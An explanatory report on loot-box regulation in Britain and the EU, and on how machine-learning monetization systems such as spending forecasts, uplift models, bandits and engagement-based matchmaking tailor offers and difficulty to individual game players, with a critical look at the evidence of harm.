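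European consumer law could in principle reach every publisher at once. The European Commission and the Dutch and Italian consumer regulators all believe it already requires sellers to disclose odds. Without enforcement, that requirement has achieved little, as the Dutch figure of 34.9% shows. Xiao and Park report that Dutch and EU consumer regulators had not acted against publishers over loot boxes, though the Dutch advertising regulator had recently begun to.

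### Britain's industry rules

Britain tried hardest to restrict loot boxes without a new law. The government decided in 2022 not to extend the Gambling Act to cover them and then convened a working group of games companies, according to DCMS's *Loot boxes in video games*. The trade body Ukie published the group's 11 principles on July 18, 2023, and companies had a year to put them into practice. Among other things, they promised to stop under-18s buying loot boxes without a parent's consent or knowledge, to tell customers about loot boxes before they download a game, to disclose the odds and to give refunds more readily.

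Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, tested three of these promises on the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games. They took one sample in January 2024 and another on July 18, 2024, the day the one-year period ended. Reviewers approved the method in advance, and Xiao and Lund decided beforehand that compliance below 80% would count as inadequate.

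| What the games were supposed to do | January sample | July sample |
|---|---|---|
| Get a parent's consent before an under-18 buys a loot box | 0% | 0% |
| Disclose loot boxes on the App Store page | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Disclose the odds of every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |

The zeros depend on how one treats a few games that refused to let a 17-year-old play at all. If those games count as compliant, the July figure rises to 12.5%. But most of these barriers were flimsy. *Coin Master* asked players to confirm that they were over 18, and the only button on the screen was "CONFIRM". All 39 games in the July sample that asked about age relied on the player's own answer.

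Ukie objected that the test ignored parental controls on the phone or console itself. This is a reasonable objection to the first row of the table, because a child whose phone requires a parent to approve every purchase has some protection even if the game adds none. But a parent who approves a currency purchase cannot know whether the currency will go toward loot boxes, because the child can decide later how to spend it. The objection does not apply to the other two rows, where a publisher could have met the App Store requirement by editing a few lines of text.

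Publishers seem to have made the improvement in the second row more because someone was checking on them than because of the principles. All 19 games that disclosed their loot boxes in July were among the 68 of 81 games that researchers had examined before. If the 19 had been spread at random over all 81, the chance of that result would be only about 2%. Xiao had also been filing complaints about individual games with regulators in several countries.

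#### Nobody enforced the promises

Xiao and Lund sent Ukie and the government a list of the games that broke the disclosure rules in June 2024, with screenshots. When they checked again after the deadline, 11 of 72 games had added the missing notice to their App Store page, and none of the 70 games with missing odds had disclosed them. All the games remained on sale, although Ukie had promised severe fines and removal from app stores (Royal Society, 2025).

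Ukie could not carry out that threat because it does not run the stores and the principles gave it no powers. Apple can remove a game, but it takes a commission of 15% to 30% on each purchase, as *What are the odds?* points out, so it loses money when a popular game disappears or its players spend less. Nobody had the power to enforce the promise about parental consent, because neither Apple's rules nor the age rating rules contained it.

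The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the advertising industry set up to police itself, has done somewhat more. It has ruled that a game's app store page is an advertisement and must disclose any loot boxes. It upheld a complaint by Xiao against the racing game *F1 Clash*, which then added a notice. *F1 Clash* and a companion app for *EA Sports FC 24* were the only games in Xiao and Lund's January sample that met both disclosure rules, and the ASA had previously criticized both publishers.

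A ruling can therefore change the game it names. Rulings have had much less effect on other games, judging by earlier research that found over 90% of social media advertisements for games with loot boxes did not mention the loot boxes. The ASA's usual penalty is to publish its criticism, but it often settles complaints privately instead. It can refer repeat offenders to authorities that can prosecute them, but its list of referrals includes no games company.

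#### The government's study of 2026

DCMS also commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy PUBLIC and published it on December 4, 2026. *Lootboxes* (PUBLIC, 2026) describes separate surveys of 2,331 parents and 2,493 schoolchildren, an inquiry with 20 participants, and an inspection of 20 games. Xiao was an expert consultant on the study, so its agreement with Xiao and Lund's results is not a fully independent check, though different people collected the data.

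The headline figure was that 45% of the children had spent money on loot boxes. According to Indie Tooling, the 1,127 children in question, aged 11 to 17, had paid for loot boxes, random rewards *or virtual currency* in the past year, so a child who bought V-Bucks and spent them on a fixed-price costume would count. The share who had paid for random rewards must therefore be 45% or less. Xiao and Park describe earlier Western European government surveys that found shares of over 20% among teenagers.

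The schools were also a convenience sample, meaning the researchers used those they could reach rather than choosing at random. PUBLIC nevertheless calls both surveys representative. The parents' survey is more likely to fit that description because it used an established national panel.

Most parents (83.8%) knew of some way to require an adult's approval for purchases, but about a third had never heard of loot boxes or the related virtual currencies. PUBLIC adds that many parents bought loot boxes for their children, and that far fewer had agreed a spending limit with them. Requiring a parent's consent would not by itself have prevented those purchases.

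Far more children said they had spent money than parents said their child had. The two surveys covered different families, so the gap does not show how many parents were unaware of their child's purchases. But 78% of the children who had paid said they used their own money, which makes it plausible that many parents never saw a charge.

The researchers played each of the 20 games for two hours and found paid loot boxes in 13, eight of them mobile games. Only two of those eight disclosed the odds of every box, and five offered no way to request a refund in the game. The sample is small, but the results are consistent with those from Xiao and Lund's much larger sample. The fieldwork ended in April 2025, before the PEGI change, so the study cannot show whether the new ratings have helped.

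#### Another plan led by the industry

DCMS concluded that the protections had "not been fully effective" and announced four areas for improvement: better age checks, more awareness of the risks, clearer information, and monitoring and reporting. The government wants no child to get loot boxes without a parent's permission, and wants parents to understand what they are permitting. Ukie will lead the work again. Its chief executive, Nick Poole, said that Ukie shares the government's aim and that parental controls, spending limits and the new PEGI ratings are already helping parents.

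Three of the four areas largely repeat the promises of 2023. The fourth, monitoring and reporting, responds to what went wrong, since a published list of games that break the rules would attract the kind of attention that made some publishers comply. Someone would still need the power to remove a game or fine its publisher. Tupikova (2026), in *UK Loot Box Plan*, reports that the plan is due in late January 2027 and that the government will consider legislation if progress is too slow, a promise similar to one it made in 2022.

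### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a much stricter approach on November 11, 2026. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. According to its explanatory memorandum, the proposal grew out of a review of how consumer law worked between 2017 and 2023, which found that the law was still useful but had gaps online. The European Parliament had also passed resolutions calling for rules on loot boxes and in-game currencies.

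The directive works through 27 sets of national law, whereas the Digital Fairness Act would be a regulation and apply directly in every member state. The Act also covers dark patterns and addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*), but Articles 14 to 16 are the ones written for games. *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes, virtual currencies* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026) quotes these articles from a draft that leaked the day before publication. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) describes the proposal as the Commission presented it.

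| Article | Rule for all players | Extra rule for minors |
|---|---|---|
| 14: virtual currencies | The game shows what each item costs in real money | Paid currency stays off until a parent approves it |
| 15: "paid-for variable reward systems" | The game shows the odds and lets players switch the system off | No sales |
| 16: pay-to-win and pay-to-progress | None | No sales |

Article 14 deals with the confusion that virtual currencies cause. Petrov explains that the displayed price must leave out bulk discounts and promotions. *Genshin Impact* would presumably have to show the smallest bundle's rate, about $2.64 per draw, even to a player who had bought a large bundle at a lower rate. Players would not have to do the division that Ferguson thought they could do themselves, but the displayed price would not show the cost of a *prize*, which also depends on the odds.

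The term "variable reward systems" in Article 15 covers card packs and prize wheels as well as loot boxes. It would include *EA Sports FC* packs whether or not they count as a game of their own and whether or not players can sell the footballers. Adults could still buy them. The switch would most help adults who want to stop, but how much it helps depends on how easily they can turn the boxes back on in a weak moment.

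The leaked draft required games to show the probability of getting each item. Petrov describes the published rule as covering the *types* of item and the odds for each type. If that permits a single figure for all "legendary" prizes, publishers could comply without giving players enough information to work out their chance of getting the hero they want. South Korea's law expressly rules this out.

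Article 16 extends to purchases that involve no chance. It would stop a game from selling a minor a powerful hero at a fixed price, or a paid way past a level that the publisher has made artificially hard. Without this rule, a publisher that could no longer sell random draws to children might sell them progress instead. It would also have a reason to make levels harder, since harder stages sharply raised revenue in Amano and Simonov's simulation. But artificial obstacles will be difficult to distinguish from ordinary hard levels, because difficulty is part of what makes a game enjoyable.

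#### When is a game directed at minors?

The rules for minors apply if a game is directed at them, or if the company is "aware with reasonable certainty" that a particular player is under 18. Evidence that a game is directed at minors can include its age rating, marketing and account data. Under the leaked draft, a game has a significant audience of minors once a quarter of its players are under 18.

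Two trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, say that this would in practice treat every game rated below PEGI 18 as directed at children. Since June 2026, selling loot boxes has given a game a rating of at least PEGI 16. Petrov points out that, on the trade bodies' reading, a PEGI 16 rating given for selling loot boxes would help put the game in the group that may not sell them. A publisher that wanted to keep loot boxes would need a PEGI 18 rating, and would still have to refuse any player it knew to be a minor.

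The trade bodies' reading is the broadest one available. In both versions an age rating can count as evidence but does not settle the matter, and a company might answer it with reliable figures on who actually plays. Such figures may be hard to produce, since in Britain even the games that asked for an age accepted whatever players entered. The "reasonable certainty" test for individual players could also reward companies for not checking ages, because a company that checks carefully will find more minors and lose more sales than one that does not.

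#### The dispute over the proposal

The two trade bodies called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" on the day it appeared. They said it would cripple the European games industry, leave players with fewer games and undermine protections that already work, such as PEGI ratings, parental controls and spending tools, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). Ilkka Paananen, chief executive of the Finnish publisher Supercell, had warned a year earlier that stricter rules on virtual currencies would hurt European companies without protecting players.

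The British results cast doubt on the claim that existing protections work. Parental controls are widely available and most parents know of them, but companies largely failed to keep their own promises on consent and disclosure. The complaint that bans are disproportionate is stronger. The German trade association, *game*, objects that the same bans would apply to a 6-year-old and a 17-year-old. An outright ban also prevents parents who understand card packs from letting a 17-year-old buy one, whereas the British aim and the *Genshin Impact* settlement both leave that choice to parents.

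BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, welcomed the Act as a way to give people back control over the time and money they spend online. The switches and price labels fit that aim fairly well for adults. For minors, the Act has to be justified as protection, and the evidence that loot boxes lead some young people to start gambling gives that argument some support. The fixed-price purchases in Article 16 lack comparable evidence. Such purchases did not predict later gambling in Brooks and Clark's study, so the case against them has to be about overspending and pressure.

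As of early December 2026, the proposal is with the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, and both can amend it. The new rules would apply from 12 months after the Act enters into force. In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could itself investigate a company and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. National regulators would still handle all other cases, and for years they have had the power to act against companies that hide the odds.

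## How does a system learn what to offer each player?

An adaptive monetization system records what players do, forecasts how much each one will spend, estimates how much an offer would change that spending, and chooses an offer. It then records the player's response and repeats the cycle. A publisher can also use these steps separately, for example by forecasting spending without personalizing offers.

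### Forecasting spending from the first week

*SHORE* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting model built partly at the game company AviaGames. Its inputs include how long someone plays each day, how many sessions they start, what they win, and their age, gender and region. The item recommender in *Large-scale User Game Lifecycle Representation Learning* (2025) also uses favorite characters, character levels, match results and past spending in the game's store.

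SHORE uses a player's first seven days to forecast their lifetime value, the money they will bring in over a set period. Sun and colleagues set that period at 60 days because spending in their data rose quickly for two months and then leveled off.

The forecast is difficult because most players pay nothing and a few pay a great deal. A common method estimates two quantities and multiplies them:

expected spending = chance of paying × average amount if the player pays

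A player with a 10% chance of spending $12 and one with a 0.1% chance of spending $1,200 both have an expected spend of $1.20. The method also assumes that the amounts people pay follow one standard curve, though real spending often doesn't, and a few huge spenders can distort the results. SHORE instead divides spending into brackets and estimates the chance that a player will exceed each one. It also forecasts spending over 15 and 30 days, so it can learn from newer players before their 60 days are up. In live use, its prediction error was 48% lower than an existing model's. That figure is relative, so forecasts for individual players could still be far off.

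*Mobile Gamer Lifetime Value Prediction via Objective Decomposition and Reconstruction* (2025) instead describes a model that forecasts how many purchases a player will make at each price, then adds up their value. For example, four purchases at $5 and one at $50 give $70. The researchers tested the model in automated auctions for advertising space, where a company can bid much more to reach a person it expects to spend $70 than one it expects to spend $1. Publishers can therefore start selecting likely heavy spenders before they install the game.

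### Would the player have bought it anyway?

A forecast of spending does not tell the publisher what an offer would achieve. For that it needs the uplift, which is the difference the offer makes. *Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Causal Marketing* (2018) defines uplift as the expected outcome with the offer minus the expected outcome without it. For a player with record *x* and an offer *a*, this is

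uplift(*x*, *a*) = E[*Y* | *x*, *a*] − E[*Y* | *x*, no offer]

where *Y* is the outcome, such as money spent this week, and E means the average over players with the same record.

The people most likely to buy are often not the ones whom an offer influences most, as *Uplift Modeling for Multiple Treatments with Cost Optimization* (2019) points out. Suppose a publisher is thinking of cutting a $10 bundle to $8 for two players:

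| | Keen player | Reluctant player |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying at $10 | 60% | 2% |
| Chance of buying at $8 | 65% | 10% |
| Average revenue at $10 | $6.00 | $0.20 |
| Average revenue at $8 | $5.20 | $0.80 |
| Uplift from the discount | −$0.80 | +$0.60 |

A system that sent discounts to the likeliest buyers would lose money on the keen player, who would probably have paid full price.

A publisher cannot observe the same player both with and without an offer at once, so it withholds the offer from a random group and compares similar players. When there are several possible offers, it has to estimate both the effect of giving any offer and the effect of choosing a particular one. *Multi-Treatment Multi-Task Uplift Modeling for Enhancing User Growth* (2024) describes a model for an online gaming platform that estimates these two effects separately.

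### Choosing the offer

A contextual bandit is a learning method that tries different actions, observes the reward from each and gradually learns which one works best for each kind of user. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to find the one that pays best. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) breaks each round into three steps: the algorithm observes the context, picks an action and receives a reward. In a game, the context is the player's record, the action is an offer, and the reward might be the money the player then spends.

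The algorithm sometimes tries offers other than the one with the best results so far, because that offer's early success may have been luck. A simple version might show that offer to 90% of players and a random one to the other 10%.

Reinforcement learning extends this to sequences of actions. The system looks for the policy π that maximizes

*J*(π) = E[ *r*₀ + δ*r*₁ + δ²*r*₂ + … + δᵀ*r*ᵀ ], where *a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ)

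- *x*ₜ is the player's record on day *t*, and *a*ₜ is the offer that the policy makes in response.
- *r*ₜ is the reward on day *t* (written *r*ᵀ for the last day), such as purchases plus advertising revenue.
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If δ is 0.99, a dollar that arrives in 30 days counts as about 74 cents.
- *T* is the last day that counts, for example day 60.
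- E is the average over all players and over chance events, such as whether a player happens to open the game.

A contextual bandit maximizes only the immediate reward, *r*₀. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, it treats each action as having no effect on later situations. In a game this is only an approximation, since a player who gets a discount today may wait for another one tomorrow. Full reinforcement learning can account for such delayed effects, but it needs more data to learn them. Bandits are simpler to run, and most of the recent commercial examples below use them.

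Google's Firebase, a toolkit for app developers, includes a ready-made bandit that chooses settings for each user. The developer enters up to five alternatives and picks an objective. Firebase's *Maximize Revenue with Remote Config Personalization* (2023) suggests maximizing either the virtual currency that players spend or the value of the advertisements they see. The algorithm tries each alternative for 24 hours at a time and generally needs about 14 days of exploration, after which it can run indefinitely. The results page compares its performance with a baseline group's.

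Developers can also track two other measures, including time spent in the app, but the algorithm doesn't use them. If one gets worse, the system will keep optimizing for its objective until someone intervenes.

### How a policy can single out people who struggle to stop

Suppose a publisher can show each player either a $5 bundle or a $50 chest with a countdown timer. Ordinary players make up 90% of users, and the other 10% have poor control over their spending. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic would apply to real ones.

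| | Ordinary players (90%) | Players with poor control (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who buy the bundle if offered it | 5% | 10% |
| Share who buy the chest if offered it | 0.1% | 3% |
| Average revenue from offering the bundle | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Average revenue from offering the chest | $0.05 | $1.50 |

Offering everyone the bundle earns 0.9 × $0.25 + 0.1 × $0.50 = $0.275 per player. Offering everyone the chest earns $0.195, so a publisher that had to make every player the same offer would choose the bundle.

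A learned policy can offer ordinary players the bundle and players with poor control the chest. Revenue is then 0.9 × $0.25 + 0.1 × $1.50 = $0.375 per player, or 36% more. Ordinary players pay the same as before, so the whole gain comes from the players with poor control, whose share of revenue rises from 18% to 40%.

The system can learn to treat vulnerable players differently without a variable for vulnerability, as long as some record differs between the groups, such as several purchases within an hour. Real signals are imperfect, but even a crude one can be profitable. Suppose this one picks out 70% of the players with poor control and, by mistake, 10% of ordinary players. Nine in every 16 players it picks out are then ordinary. Offering the chest to this group and the bundle to everyone else still earns about $0.327 per player, roughly half of the possible gain.

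The system also does not need to be confident about any individual. If *q* is the share of a group with poor control, the chest earns more than the bundle when

1.50*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) > 0.50*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*)

which is true whenever *q* is above one sixth. The policy would learn to show the chest to any recognizable group in which more than one player in six has poor control.

The system could learn this quickly. If the publisher tried each offer on 5,000 players from the mixed group above, the chest would bring in about $3,400 and the bundle about $1,800, a gap too large to be due to chance.

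The policy would be the same if the 10% were wealthy collectors, so it is a reason to investigate who the buyers are, not proof that the system exploits anyone. The next section covers whether personalized offers and prices leave players worse off overall.

### Testing prices on players

All of these methods depend on data from players who received different offers at random. An A/B test is the simplest way to get it. The publisher splits players into random groups, shows each group a different offer and compares the results.

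In 2017, players of the racing game *CSR Racing 2* found that the same car was offered to different players at $4.99, $14.99 or $34.99. The publisher, Zynga, said it had set the prices at random as a test, and apologized after an outcry. *Dynamic Pricing, Personalized Offers, and Modern Gaming* (Grosso, 2017) treats the episode as a rare public view of a common practice. Grosso founded a company that sells dynamic pricing to game publishers, so he knew the business but also had an interest in presenting it as normal. The results of a random test can show which kinds of players will pay $34.99. A publisher could then move from random prices to personalized ones and charge those players more.

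Price tests are now a standard service. Roblox, a platform where users make and sell games, runs them for its creators. Roblox's *price optimization* explains that groups of players see different prices for the same product, and the platform adopts a new price only if it raises total revenue. According to Roblox's *Managed pricing*, new games and new items take part by default, though creators can opt out. The platform also adjusts prices by region, to between 30% and 100% of the standard price. The price a player pays can therefore depend on their region and test group, but Roblox does not describe setting prices for individuals.

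Roblox (2025) says that creators who ran a price test earned a median of 4% more, and that many of the tests recommended lower prices. Google's *price experiments in play console* (2023) quotes the developer Space Ape as saying that such tests increased its purchases by 20% to 40%, depending on the market. More purchases do not always mean more revenue, since a 20% price cut that led to 20% more purchases would reduce revenue by 4%.

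### Making the game easier to raise spending

Publishers can adjust other parts of a game besides price, such as its difficulty. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyzes a field experiment in which a company changed the difficulty of a free puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush*. Players could pay for boosters that made a level easier. From level 40, they also met a gate every 20 levels, where they had to wait five days or pay about $1 to continue.

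The experiment covered about 330,000 players who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week. The company randomly assigned 41.8% of them to a system that made the game easier and left the rest at normal difficulty. Each night, the system counted the rounds each treated player had played over the previous seven days and made the next day's boards easier for those who had played fewer. The mildest setting made pieces of the same color 20% more likely to appear together, and the strongest made them up to 100% more likely to, though the levels themselves looked the same.

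| First day of the experiment | Normal difficulty | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a round | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds per player | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Players who returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Players who returned within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Chance of using a booster in a round | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Rounds with a real-money purchase, per 1,000 players | 5.7 | 6.9 |

The company had expected players to spend more when the game was harder. Players with easier boards used fewer boosters per round, but they played more rounds and were more likely to pay when they reached a gate, so their total spending rose even on the first day. After 30 days they had played about ten more rounds than the control group, and the gap in spending had kept growing.

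Ascarza and colleagues estimate the extra revenue at $0.07 or $0.08 per player over 30 days (the paper gives both figures), which is $70,000 or $80,000 per million players. About four fifths of it comes from purchases and the rest from advertising. The estimate is rough because the company disguised its sales figures and did not share its advertising revenue.

Differences in the players and games studied may explain why these results seem to conflict with Amano and Simonov's simulation, in which harder stages more than doubled revenue. The experiment included only players who were already losing interest, while the simulation covered all players of a different game, where a few heavy spenders supplied most of the revenue. Making a game easier for players who are about to quit and harder for those who are sure to stay may raise revenue. Neither study tested that combination, but a system that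 set difficulty to maximize revenue could arrive at it.

The experiment tested a difficulty rule that the company's staff wrote, not a learned policy, but its results show what such a policy could learn. Players who had bought something before level 20 produced more than twice the average extra revenue. Players stuck on a level responded by playing more, but apart from payments at gates, their spending rose no more than other players' did.

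### Choosing opponents to keep people playing

In games where people play against each other, the choice of opponent also affects whether they come back. Most matchmaking systems pair people of similar skill. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), short for "engagement optimized matchmaking", instead proposes choosing the pairs that keep the most people playing. Several of the paper's co-authors were at Electronic Arts.

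They first looked at how often players of an Electronic Arts game stopped playing for at least a week after different runs of results:

| Last three matches, most recent last | Share who stopped |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose a player who has just lost twice meets one who has just won twice. If the first player wins, their risks of stopping add up to about 7.6% (2.7% + 4.9%). If the first player loses, the total is 8.8% (5.1% + 3.7%). A system designed to keep both playing should therefore favor pairings in which the player on the losing streak is likely to win, even if that makes the match less balanced.

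The proposed system does this for everyone who is waiting. One model predicts the result of each possible match from the players' skill, and another predicts each player's risk of stopping after that result. An algorithm then finds the set of pairs *M* with the lowest total risk:

minimize Σ [ *c*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) + *c*(*s*ⱼ, *s*ᵢ) ] over all pairs (*i*, *j*) in *M*

Here *s*ᵢ is player *i*'s record, including skill and recent results, and *c*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) is the risk that player *i* stops playing after facing player *j*.

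Chen and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. With 200 to 500 players waiting, the system kept an average of 0.7% more of them playing after one match than pairing by skill did. With only 100 waiting, it kept slightly fewer than pairing by skill. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the 0.7% advantage repeated in full after every match, it could grow to 15% over 20 matches (1.007²⁰ ≈ 1.15).

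The simulation is weaker evidence than a live experiment would be. It used the same model to choose the pairs and to determine who stopped playing afterwards, so it assumed that the model's predictions were correct. Real players might also notice that their wins seemed arranged. The paper reports no live use, although it mentions that the objective could be changed from engagement to spending.

### What companies have patented

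An Activision patent filing describes a matchmaking system that would match a novice with an expert who uses a particular weapon, in the hope that the novice will want to buy it. King, Delfabbro and colleagues, in *Unfair play?* (2019), found this filing by searching Google Patents for documents on games and microtransactions. They narrowed 429 results to 13 that described ways of encouraging purchases, and 12 of those used player data to tailor the offers.

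One filing by the mobile publisher Kabam describes loot boxes whose odds depend on how much the player has spent. Another Kabam patent covers bundles that cost more for players who care less about price. Other filings describe offers that get worse as more people accept them, and a system that chooses offers for players who have never paid, based on what similar players tend to accept.

A patent filing is evidence that a company thought an idea was worth protecting, but not that any game used it. King and colleagues warn that their 13 documents do not represent the industry, and that companies leave many inventions unpatented to keep them secret. The figure of 12 in 13 is therefore not an estimate of the share of games that tailor offers.

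### What is known to be in use

Some personalized loot boxes have reached players, and in at least one game players did not all face the same odds. Grosso showed two versions of the "giant chest" in Supercell's *Clash Royale* in 2017. One player, who was close to upgrading a card called Bats, got a chest that guaranteed at least 106 Bats cards. Another, who had bought things before but not recently, got a different chest in a discounted bundle.

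Grosso also estimated that at least five of the ten highest-earning mobile games already used machine learning and personalization to tailor offers and prices. Nine years later, the consultancy Bain (2026) wrote that "only a small number" of gaming companies were beginning to build systems that make decisions in real time for each player. Both statements can be true if most publishers sort players into groups and test offers on each group, which Bain does not count as true personalization. But both sources have a commercial interest, since Grosso's firm was selling to publishers worried about seeming unusual and Bain sells to publishers worried about falling behind.

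Bain reports that a large free-to-play company replaced its scheduled promotions with a contextual bandit from Braze, a software firm that is Bain's business partner. The system tried thousands of combinations of triggers and offers to find those most likely to turn a free player into a paying one. Revenue per player in that campaign rose by more than half. This is the vendor's success story, and it doesn't name the game or mention a control group. The revenue figure also covers only one campaign, so some of the increase may have come from purchases that players would otherwise have made elsewhere in the game.

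A much larger test outside games found a smaller gain. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) describes a retailer that randomly assigned half of its more than 20 million customers to a new algorithm for choosing discounts. Average revenue per customer was 4.5% higher in this group than under the old algorithm, and the retailer then adopted the new one for everybody. The new algorithm gave most customers either a small or a large discount, while the old one had given more medium discounts. The test's size and random assignment make this figure far more credible than Bain's, though it measures the improvement over an existing algorithm, not the total effect of personalization.

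Researchers have also described live systems in games and related products. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a bandit that learns from uplift to personalize part of a fantasy sports platform's contest catalog for over 6 million users. An A/B test showed a significant improvement in the platform's combined measure of success, and the team is now extending the system to more of the catalog. The recommender in *Large-scale User Game Lifecycle Representation Learning* ran in a popular video game, which the paper calls only "A". The researchers judged it by the share of players who bought what it recommended.

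Smaller studios can buy similar systems. Metica, which sells bandits that set prices, bundles and the number of advertisements, says a game needs only about 1,000 daily players to start using them. SuperScale says in *What is mobile game / app monteization?* that its software creates up to 100,000 different offers and distributes them to players every day. These are sales claims, but Metica's low minimum is plausible for a bandit that chooses among a few options.

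Google's Firebase reports that Halfbrick, the studio behind *Fruit Ninja*, let the bandit decide when and how often to show full-screen advertisements. The average number per user rose from 3.4 to 4.2, and revenue per daily user rose by 16%. These figures measure only advertisements and revenue, so they do not establish Google's claim that each player got the "optimal number of ads" and a better experience.

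## Does fitting offers and design to each user add to the harm?

Higher revenue can come from players who are glad to get an offer or from players who later regret accepting it. Critics of adaptive systems often combine three claims: that designs meant to prolong play or raise spending do harm, that fitting them to each user adds to the harm, and that the added harm falls mainly on at-risk users. Each claim needs its own evidence. A daily reward could keep players up too late even if everyone got the same one, and personalized prices could cost each player a few cents more without seriously hurting anyone.

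There is good evidence that prompts and obstacles raise spending, and a betting experiment links marketing messages to harm. Researchers know much less about what personalization adds to these effects.

### Designs that keep people playing and paying

A puzzle game launched in 2013 stopped players at a locked gate every 20 levels, starting at level 40. To pass, they could buy a key for 70 coins (about $1), invite a friend on Facebook, or collect enough stars by playing well or replaying old levels. The company removed the star option for a random 68% of new players. *Price Discrimination and Big Data* (Pape, Helmers and colleagues, 2021) reports that 10.6% of the players without this option who reached the first gate paid real money for a key, compared with 7.7% in the standard game. About half got through in both groups.

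The company also showed another random group its first gate at level 20. These players then knew that gates existed, so they had a reason to save their free starting coins and replay levels for more stars. Players who don't plan ahead like this are easier to charge later. Among players who already had enough stars to pass that gate, Pape and colleagues found no sign of either response over the next 20 levels.

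Removing a free route raised spending, as did easier boards in the experiment Ascarza and colleagues analyzed. Neither experiment measured harm, and spending an extra dollar harms few people.

In *Playing to Pay*, Lee, Imteyaz and Savage (2025) counted such features in 40 of the most popular mobile games in South Korea. They played each game for two to four hours and watched videos of 13 large online role-playing games, where some sales pitches appear only after long play.

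| Feature | What it does | Games out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily login reward | Gives players something for returning each day | 38 |
| Loot boxes | Sell random items | 37 |
| Battle pass | Rewards progress, often with more for players who pay | 31 |
| First-purchase bonus | Adds extra value to a player's first payment | 17 |
| Time gate | Makes players wait or pay | 9 |
| Complete gacha | Holds back the main prize until players collect a full random set | 3 |

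The last row describes the design that Japan declared illegal in 2012. In *Lineage 2M*, players had to draw ten different parts to make one powerful item, and nine parts were worth nothing without the tenth.

Lee and colleagues attribute the pull of login rewards to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. On this account, a player who skips a day feels they have lost something. This is plausible, but counting features cannot test it. Comparing games would not help much either, because only two of the 40 had no login reward. A company would have to switch the reward off for a random group of players and ask whether they were happier with how much they played.

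Social apps use similar techniques, such as streaks, autoplay and endless scrolling. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a think tank report with input from companies including Apple, Tencent and TikTok, warns that regulation could take away the benefits of such features from people who use them responsibly. It also warns that intrusive rules could drive vulnerable users to less safe services. These concerns are reasonable, but they are predictions, and experiments could test whether the features do more good than harm.

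### What does €13.7 billion a year include?

The European Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Fairness Act estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer detriment, the losses people suffer as buyers and users (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The figure includes the value of lost time.

The Commission had earlier estimated the financial harm from problems online at €7.9 billion a year or more, not counting lost time or effects on mental health. That estimate covers harm that already occurs, while the newer one covers harm that the Act could prevent, so subtracting one from the other does not give the value of the lost time.

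Putting a price on lost time generally means multiplying the number of people affected by the hours each one loses and the value of an hour. The total depends heavily on the value chosen for an hour. In an invented example where 100 million people each lose ten hours a year, the annual loss is €10 billion at €10 an hour and €5 billion at €5 an hour.

The answer also depends on which hours count as lost. Time spent trying to cancel a subscription is clearly lost, but time spent in a game is lost only if the player would rather have done something else, and records of playing time don't show that.

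A Euronews column (2025), written for an organization that had lobbied the Commission, complained that nobody had weighed the €7.9 billion against the benefits of personalization. It said personalized advertising brings EU businesses at least €100 billion in additional sales. But sales don't measure what consumers gain, because they include purchases people regret.

The €13.7 billion covers the whole Act, including its rules on subscriptions and influencer marketing. It is not an estimate of the harm done by games and does not separate the effect of personalization from that of designs everyone sees.

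### Personalized prices in a puzzle game

Pape and colleagues also used data from the puzzle game to estimate who would gain and lose from personalized prices. The data covered the first 15 days for each of 292,179 people who installed the game on Apple devices over six days in 2013.

Every key cost 70 coins, but players started with 70 free coins and had spent different amounts of them by the time they reached a gate, so some needed to buy more coins than others. This variation made it possible to study how players respond to price, which a fixed price would normally prevent. Part of the variation came from luck, because players who had narrowly failed several levels due to bad draws had more reason to spend coins on extra moves. Pape and colleagues used those near failures to help separate the effect of price from differences between players.

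In simplified form, their model gives the value of buying a key as

*u* = *v* − *s* × *p*

where *v* is how much the player wants to continue, *s* is the player's sensitivity to price, and *p* is the price in coins. Both *v* and *s* vary with the player's skill, device and country. The player compares *u* with the value of inviting a friend or quitting. Pape and colleagues then searched for the prices that would earn the company the most. In these simulations, players could no longer use their free coins to open gates.

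The results below are for one million players. Consumer surplus is the difference between what players were willing to pay and what they paid.

| How the company sets the price | Average price of a key | Revenue | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it did in 2013 | 36 coins, after free coins | $11,000 | – |
| Best single price for everyone | 45 coins | $49,000 | −$36,900 |
| Price based on skill | 45 coins | $49,000 | −$38,300 |
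| Separate price for each player | 45 coins | $50,000 | −$38,000 |

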